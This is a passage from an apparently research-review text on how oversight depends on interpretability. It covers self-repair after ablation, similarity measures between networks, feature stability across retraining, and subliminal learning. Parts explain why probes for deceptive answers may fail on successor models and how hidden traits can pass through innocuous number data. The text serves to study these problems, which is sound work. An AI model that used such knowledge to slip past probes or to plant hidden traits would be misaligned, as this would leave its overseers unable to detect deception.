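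There were two reasons. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. They occurred even though the model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

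Later work made the 70 per cent figure look less general. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units within an attention layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. Some of the self-repair occurred because a transformer rescales its running list of numbers before scoring the next token, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. On average, this rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

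Other evidence suggests that many apparent repairs come from parts that were already active. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, even when nobody has interfered with the model. Weakening one layer's output weakened the next layer's correction almost in proportion.

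Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted it by degrees and measured how much each later part, r, supported the correct verdict. The results were close to a straight line:

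E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_rλ

E_r is the part's support for the verdict. λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is neutral (favouring neither answer) and −1 when it is reversed. The constant own_r is the part's support when the signal is neutral, and the slope γ_r is negative for a part that works against the signal. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1, the part lowers support for the correct verdict by 0.5 when the signal is intact and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral. Someone who tested only those two settings might think a backup had switched on, although the part followed the same rule in both.

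Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings in between. This is strong evidence, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer and doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way.

There is still a case for true backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The right name normally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three main heads that copy it reduced the lead by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensated. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then checks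 which other heads have become more important. It scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.5 for chance.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the same task and model, and interpret the reported backup as the release of opposition that was already there. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fitted the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour, because standing opposition can be measured before the intervention and its strength can be partly predicted from the weights, whereas a dormant backup may become visible only after the intervention has failed.

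The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with names to compare Pythia models after removing heads whose direct contribution to the right name's lead was 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a loss of about 0.38. When they rounded the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers instead, 55 per cent of the damage reached the output in the smaller model and 91 per cent in the larger one. A small model's tolerance of damage is therefore poor evidence of how well a larger model will tolerate it, even within one family.

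These experiments support the MoSSAIC warning that a behaviour can continue after the part that normally produces it is removed. They are weaker evidence that networks contain a different mechanism as a backup. A part that stops opposing a signal is not doing the task in another way. Backup heads that copy a name much as the main heads did are more like the ferrets' rewired cortex, where the same mechanism operates in a new place.

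## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

Two networks can produce identical outputs with very different hidden layers, but the networks that developers train may differ much less than they could. To find out, researchers need to score how alike two representations are, and every such score leaves out some differences. Researchers using different scores have studied the same models and disagreed about whether AI systems are coming to represent the world in the same way.

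### Two measures and what they leave out

To compare two networks, researchers usually give both the same inputs and compare how each network relates those inputs to one another. For example, if one network places "cat" near "dog" and far from "car", they check whether the other does too. They rarely compare the networks node by node, because the order of the nodes in a layer is arbitrary.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each node, after subtracting each column's average. Then

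CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The other common measure is mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to it in each network, N(i) and N′(i), and finds what share of the two lists overlaps. The score is the average over all n inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

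Suppose three networks, P, Q and R, each have a single hidden node, which takes these values for eight words:

| Word | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitten | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| puppy | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| car | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| van | 21 | 4 | 23 |
| boat | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| ship | 24 | 24 | 24 |

P puts the animal words at one end and the vehicle words at the other, with each word beside the one closest to it in meaning. Q keeps those pairs but swaps the positions of the dog words and the road-vehicle words. R keeps animals and vehicles apart but pairs "cat" with "dog" and "kitten" with "puppy".

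With k = 1, mKNN is 1 for P and Q, which agree on every word's nearest neighbour, and 0 for P and R, which agree on none. CKA ranks the pairs in the opposite order. Each network's values average 12, and their squared differences from 12 add up to 820. Multiplying P's differences by Q's and adding the results gives 242, so their CKA is 242² / (820 × 820), or about 0.09. For P and R the sum is 812, so their CKA is 0.98.

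mKNN takes no account of how far away the neighbours are, or of how the more distant words are arranged. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it barely registers the small-scale rearrangement in R, even if that is where the distinction an overseer cares about lies. Neither measure registers a reflection. If we replace every value in P with 24 minus that value, both measures give the original and the reflected copy a perfect score of 1. But a detector that fires when the node exceeds 12 picks out the vehicles in the original and the animals in the copy.

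Some older measures ignore even more differences. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats two representations as the same if any invertible linear map turns one into the other, as the matrix Q did in the network that adds two numbers. Such a map need not change the outputs, but Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against ignoring it. If a layer has at least as many nodes as there are test inputs, a linear map can usually turn any representation into any other, so the measure can't distinguish between them. Gradient descent also responds to how far each direction is stretched, so networks that differ in this way may learn differently. CKA therefore ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

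The measures were tested on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each measure was used to find the layer in one network most similar to a given layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while two versions of CCA did so 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the time. In transformers, all the measures passed. This is good evidence that CKA detects something that training reproduces, but an overseer might still need to know about differences that it ignores.

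### When equal outputs fix the last layer

For the last layer of many models, mathematicians can say exactly how much freedom equal outputs leave. These models turn an input x into a vector f(x), called the embedding, and have another vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. The probability of an output is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum covers every possible output y′. This class includes GPT-style language models, whose outputs are tokens, and many image classifiers.

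Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem that earlier researchers had proved. If two models of this class have embeddings of the same size and give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, then a single invertible matrix A converts one model's embeddings into the other's:

f(x) = A f′(x)

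The proof compares pairs of outputs. Dividing the probability of y by the probability of a reference output y₀ cancels the sum, and the logarithm of the result is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Each output y therefore gives a linear equation for f(x), and enough varied outputs determine f(x). The second model's embedding satisfies equations with the same log ratios but different unembeddings, so the two embeddings can differ only by a linear map.

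The theorem requires the embeddings and unembeddings to spread across every dimension of the space. Language models can easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while its embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions.

This is encouraging for overseers, because a linear probe on one model's final embeddings must have an exact counterpart in the other model, even if the architectures differ. But Nielsen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a similar result holds for earlier layers, and two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities.

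### When outputs are only close

Researchers usually measure how close two models' outputs are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single input it is

Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p and q are the two models' probabilities. Each output counts in proportion to p(y), so unlikely outputs hardly matter. Suppose two models are almost certain that a picture shows a truck, but one gives "ship" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 1 in 100 million. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 9.2, yet "ship" adds only about 0.0009 to the divergence.

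Nielsen and colleagues prove that, as a result, two models can be as close as we like in KL divergence while no linear map comes near to matching their embeddings. Their construction has these steps:

1. Give every label an unembedding of the same length, pointing in its own direction, like the hours on a clock face. Each input's embedding points most nearly towards its correct label.
2. Make a second model by shuffling the labels around the clock. Move each embedding along with its label, keeping the angle between them the same.
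3. Lengthen all the unembeddings in both models.

After step 2, both models still give the same label the highest probability for every input, but they differ in which labels are next most likely. Step 3 pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 without changing the embeddings, so this difference contributes less and less to the divergence. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map matches the embeddings perfectly, never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both fit their training data almost perfectly and still represent it in unrelated ways.

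Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Nielsen and colleagues limited the embeddings to two dimensions so that they could be plotted. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, but between automobiles and horses in a retrained copy. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Equally good networks can therefore arrange categories differently, though this example doesn't show that networks with nearly identical outputs do so, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Fitting ten categories into two dimensions may also have made some of the arrangement arbitrary.

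A stricter distance between outputs does guarantee similar representations. This "log-likelihood variance" distance measures how much the gap between the two models' log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels, after some rescaling. Because it uses logarithms, an unlikely label can count as much as a likely one. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. The guarantee is weak in practice because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.000125 for a model with 4,000 dimensions. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply.

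Wider networks may be more alike than the theorems require. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 nodes per layer, on an artificial classification task. On average, the wider networks were closer by the stricter distance and had more similar representations. The distances also varied less between pairs of networks.

Small differences in unlikely outputs can matter a great deal after distillation. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to recognize 33 kinds of bird and to make an attribute of each picture, such as crest colour, readable from the final layer. They trained some student models to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing KL divergence, and others to match its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

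| Model | Correct bird | Attribute recovered by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits | 92% | 72–75% |

Guessing the attribute would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The students trained on KL divergence were slightly better than the teacher at naming birds, but a new probe could recover almost none of the attributes from them. This was a small model with ten-dimensional embeddings, and no one had trained the students to keep the attributes readable. The experiment still shows that a successor can match the original at a task while losing the information that an overseer used to read from it.

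### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Although well-trained models can differ, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that in practice they are becoming more alike. They claimed that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on either would gradually recover the reality behind them.

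Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones able to do more tasks had more similar representations than the weaker models did. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then used mKNN to check whether images that were neighbours in one model had captions that were neighbours in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the agreement.

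They proposed three causes:

- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
- Networks tend to learn simple solutions, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so.

Block expected shared pressures like these to make separate realizers alike. Huh and colleagues also described an idealized world in which certain models would learn exactly the same similarities from pictures as from text. They assumed that every picture and sentence captures an event completely, which they accept is unrealistic. For example, a caption cannot convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

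Their highest score for vision and language was 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that means an average of 1.6 in common. They also left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Unrelated representations usually score above 0. The mKNN expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of images. For ten neighbours and 1,024 images, that is just under 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level. The CKA expected by chance grows with d/n, where d is the layer's width. In the comparisons they repeated, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so a wider model could score higher without having more in common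 with the other model.

Deeper models have a similar advantage. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A deeper model gives them more pairs to try, and one of them is more likely to score highly by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. The cutoff c is a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. If the real score s is above the cutoff, the corrected score is

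(s − c) / (1 − c)

and otherwise it is 0. A CKA of 0.6 with a cutoff of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed at about 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models tended to share more neighbours, but a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no similarity in how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the whole layout.

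### Relations and distances

CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole layout, while mKNN covers only neighbourhoods. CKA also uses the size of each similarity, while mKNN uses only which items are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigated which difference mattered.

They needed a measure that covers the whole layout without comparing distances, so they used minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item, like the least cable needed to connect a group of towns. For each of the 204 pairs, they counted the links that the two models' trees shared. Every pair shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

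You et al. then reduced the credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its relative length. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one model gets about 0.91 of the full credit on the most lenient setting, 0.39 on a stricter one and almost none on the strictest. On these settings, the average mKNN score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the tree score fell almost identically. A stricter test always lowers scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

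*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questions the global part of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In the paper's tests, these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the comparison of close neighbours.

They also think it is too early to rule out convergence on the whole layout. When researchers take the highest CKA over all layers, the cutoff depends on the highest chance score of any layer, and that score can rise faster with model size than the real score does. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. But even mKNN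 trends could depend on how they prepared the activations. In another family, normalizing the activations differently changed the mKNN trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

The number of test items also affects the score. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection of images from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between language ability and agreement with vision models weakened. But matching a fixed list of ten neighbours is harder in a larger collection. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the ten closest matches to a beach photograph might be any beaches, but in a collection of a million they may all have to show nearly the same scene. Shi and colleagues found that the typical mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The score expected by chance fell faster, so the measured score rose from about 2 times chance to about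 14 times.

Two studies from November 2026 support the general trend, with qualifications. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds the trend in newer language models too, provided the captions are informative enough. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which models appear most similar to the vision models.

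### What carries over to a new model

An overseer will more often compare two language models than a language model with a vision model. That should be easier, since *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds much higher agreement between models of the same kind. If neighbourhoods carry over from one model to another, an overseer can use them to look for a concept in a new model. For example, they can run a collection of honest and deceptive answers through the new model and check whether the deceptive ones still lie near one another. If they do, the new model probably represents the difference in a way that a new probe could detect.

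High similarity doesn't justify reusing the old probe's direction unless someone has also worked out how to convert it. The reflected copy of P scored perfectly on both measures, but the detector built for P picked out the wrong words when applied to the copy. The theorem about models with identical outputs guarantees that a conversion exists for the final layer, but the overseer still has to calculate it from the two models.

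Thresholds depend on distances, where the evidence for convergence is weakest. Converting a threshold from one model to another would be easy if both ranked all distances in the same order and one only stretched or compressed them. Shi and colleagues prove that two training methods can produce this pattern in a simplified model. But when they looked for it in 136 pairs of vision and language models, a flexible order-preserving curve explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line conversion did. Most of the remaining differences varied from one pair of items to another, so rescaling all distances by one rule would not remove them.

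Even finding the concept can fail, as it did with the bird attributes. Similarity scores average over many inputs, so they can be high even when the distinction an overseer needs has disappeared. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similarity alone does not establish what a representation is about. It recommends studying representations through the tasks they serve.

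A rule such as "the activation along this direction must stay below 0.7" should therefore apply only to the model it was developed on. A rule for later models could instead specify the examples of deception, the procedure for fitting a new probe to them, and how accurately that probe must classify examples that weren't used to fit it.

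## What recurs when a model is trained again or built differently

Similarity scores compare whole layers, but an overseer often wants to find a particular part again, such as an attention head that copies names or a direction linked to deception. When developers retrain a model with a new random seed, some parts reappear almost unchanged and others have no recognizable counterpart. A new architecture or training method can change more than a new seed.

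### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. The 2023 paper distinguished two versions. Under strong universality, all networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they draw on a small shared set, and which of these each network uses is random. For example, two networks trained on modular addition may both place numbers on circles but use different frequencies, which fits the weak version.

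Under strong universality, every deceptive model would use the same circuit, so an auditor who had traced it once could look for it in each new model, and its absence would be good evidence of honesty. Under weak universality, the auditor would need a catalogue of all the circuits that can produce deception. The absence of one circuit would be little evidence of honesty, but the absence of all of them would be informative if the catalogue were complete. If neither version is true, the auditor has to start over with each model.

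### Attention heads across refits

Bali and colleagues tested how far attention heads recur. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, varying the depth, the number of heads, the training method and whether the models had any layers besides attention. They trained 50 refits of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five of each 12-layer configuration, which had the design of GPT-2 small. They scored the stability of a head in four steps:

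1. Run two refits on the same prompts and record how much weight the head gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one.
2. Use cosine similarity to compare this table of weights with the table for every head in the same layer of the other refit. Average the similarity over the prompts.
3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat with all the other refits and average the results.

If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one refit and 0.5 in another, its stability is 0.7. The order of the heads doesn't affect the score, and the tables are directly comparable because both refits process the same tokens.

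The middle layers were the least stable. In one model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the scores. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores slightly, but the middle layers still scored lowest.

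Part of this dip may come from the scoring method, because the middle heads were also the least like the other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer behave similarly, any of them will have a good match in another refit, even if none has a specific counterpart. The score also measures only which tokens a head attends to. Two heads can attend to the same tokens and pass on different information, so a high score doesn't establish that they have the same functional role.

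Bali and colleagues then removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Relative to other heads in the same layer, unstable heads tended to matter more in the deeper layers than in the early ones. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence. If this pattern holds up, the heads that are hardest to find again will often be ones the model relies on.

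Developers can make heads more stable through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a common training method, with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the other updates. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, and it left their ability to predict text almost unchanged. This fits the finding by Braun and colleagues that keeping weights small removes much of the freedom in a linear network's hidden layer. Developers could therefore use weight decay to make findings about one model more likely to apply to the next.

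The residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, was consistently more stable than the heads that wrote to it. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. The largest of these models had only 124 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment by training a frontier model 50 times, which would be extremely expensive.

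### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers look for features instead of heads, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that they train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two parts:

- The encoder turns each pattern of activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
- The decoder holds a dictionary of directions, one for each place in the list. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations.

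A headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon might switch on one feature for tennis, one for each player and one for England. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In a large SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared. Some of the unshared features looked meaningful. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

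Smaller dictionaries are more consistent. When Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary and kept everything else the same, a smaller share of its features matched. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences in a model's reasoning into types using only 15 features, nearly all of which recurred.

| Study | Features in the dictionary | Matched across seeds |
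|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93% |
| Paulo and Belrose (Pythia-160M) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose (Llama 3 8B) | about 131,000 | 30% |

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a possible explanation. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of basic features, and an SAE recovers the most common ones first. A larger dictionary also has to cover rare features, for which the data contain less evidence. The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary will reappear in larger ones. In tests on models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, about 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

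### Separating the tool from the model

All the figures in the table come from retraining the SAE while the model stays the same. They measure how much the SAE varies between training runs, and don't show that two separately trained copies of a language model would share only 30 per cent of their features.

The tool's settings alone can greatly change how many features recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionary at 8,192 features and varied how many could be active at once. With 64 active, 64 per cent of features recurred in both of the other seeds, compared with 56 per cent at 128 and 3 per cent at 256. Most features at the 256 setting hardly ever switched on, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent recurred.

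Good reconstruction by an SAE is also poor evidence that its features would recur if it were retrained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens for the model Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the larger run did, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

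In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features usually responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

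The unstable features had no individual counterparts across seeds, but together they covered nearly the same region of the activation space each time. The matrix Q had a similar effect on the hidden nodes of the network that adds two numbers. An auditor could therefore be wrong to treat a missing feature as missing information, since the new SAE may have divided the same region differently.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of features matched between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model with different seeds. By comparison, 50 to 80 per cent matched between a model and a copy with a small share of its weights deleted. Changing the SAE's seed therefore made far more difference than slightly changing the model. An auditor who saw a 4 per cent match between last month's model and this month's would need to know how much of the difference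 came from the SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAE features cover similar spaces even across different language models. As with the unstable features in GPT-2, the space seems to recur more reliably than any particular way of dividing it into features.

### Development and outputs across seeds

Networks can also resemble one another in how they develop. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a model with two attention layers and 3 million parameters. For thousands of tokens in context, they estimated how small changes to each attention head's weights would affect the model's prediction. This gave each token a list of 16 numbers, one per head. They plotted these lists on a two-dimensional map, where tokens lie close together if the heads contribute to predicting them in similar ways.

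As training went on, the map separated into regions for different kinds of token, such as the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases. Tokens for spaces formed a separate region that researchers had not noticed before. Wang and colleagues repeated the process with three more seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training data, and found that much the same regions developed in much the same way. This suggests that the division of labour recurs, at least in broad outline, even though the individual weights do not. The evidence is limited because the model was tiny and the researchers compared pictures largely by eye.

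The outputs of refits are less alike than we might assume. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of five refits at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between refits throughout training and found four phases:

- For roughly the first 16 steps, all the models give every token about the same probability, so they barely differ.
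- Up to about step 256, they learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
- Up to about step 2,000, they begin to use context, and their predictions move apart.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest never do.

The models improved steadily throughout, including in the third phase. They moved closer to the patterns in real text but further from one another, which was possible because their remaining errors differed. By the end, refits agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

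Two retrained versions of a model may have nearly the same average score and still differ in unusual cases, where many safety problems arise. An overseer therefore can't assume that retraining preserves a model's function and changes only how that function is realized.

### Different architectures and training methods

Changing the architecture is a harder test than changing the seed. The most common comparison is between transformers and state-space models such as Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers by measuring how many of each input's nearest neighbours the models shared. In the final layer, pairs of transformers shared 39 per cent of neighbours and pairs that included Mamba shared 23 per cent. Every pair with Mamba did at least 35 times better than chance.

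Three-quarters of the way through the networks, the gap was only 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Three of the transformers substantially rearranged their representations in similar ways on entering the last layer, but Mamba did not. An overseer who compared only final layers would therefore underestimate how much these architectures have in common.

Other comparisons also find both shared and distinctive parts. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matched features that switched on for the same tokens across 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The vast majority had counterparts, but a few existed only in the state-space model, where they may mark points in the text at which the model resets its running summary. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread the variation in their activations across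 more directions than comparable transformers do.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The activations of Mamba and a transformer had a similarity of 0.78, but their functions had a similarity of only 0.23, and the paper classes just 5 per cent of features as transferable. The disagreement probably comes partly from what counts as the same feature. Two features can activate on the same words but affect the output differently, so they would match in a test of when features are active but not in a test of their functional roles.

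The training method can matter even when two models start from the same weights. Venhoff and colleagues compared ordinary language models with "thinking" models trained from them to work through problems step by step. They built hybrids in which the ordinary model wrote the text while a small set of added directions pushed it towards particular types of reasoning, at moments chosen with the thinking model's help. The hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the two models when the thinking model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, but only about 11 per cent when the thinking model had been distilled from another model.

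Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use mechanisms they already had, whereas distillation gave models new ones. The distilled models were equally capable, so benchmark scores would not have shown this difference. A finding about an ordinary model's mechanisms may therefore be more useful for a successor trained by reinforcement learning than for one distilled from a different model.

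### Subliminal learning

Some properties depend much more closely on particular weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a striking example, which they called subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a language model (the teacher) to love owls, or fine-tune it to prefer them.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
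3. Fine-tune a second model (the student) on the remaining numbers.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more often than before, although its training data had no visible connection with owls. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves a student closer to the teacher if both started with the same weights.

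A small example shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a network has one hidden node with a value of 1. The network doubles this value to get a "number" output of 2 and triples it to get an "owl" score of 3. Fine-tuning raises the hidden value to 1.2, so the resulting teacher has a number output of 2.4 and an owl score of 3.6. A copy of the original network then learns to match the teacher's number output by changing only its hidden value. That value has to rise to 1.2, so the copy's owl score also rises to 3.6.

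A second student starts with the same number output of 2 and owl score of 3, but calculates them from two separate hidden nodes. Training it to give a number output of 2.4 changes only the node for that output, so its owl score stays at 3. The two students end up different even though they started with the same outputs and received the same training.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether language models pass on traits through meaningful associations or accidental ones. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or because its weights happen to link cats with certain numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times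 as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which supports the accidental explanation. Like the wartime pilots' dental pain, these associations are accidents of wiring that we would not expect to find in a differently built system.

But later work shows that the teacher and student do not strictly need to share starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the two had in common. The researchers compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model that had no added preference, and counted the runs in which a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows their results for the Pythia models, with gains in percentage points over a matched control.

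| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

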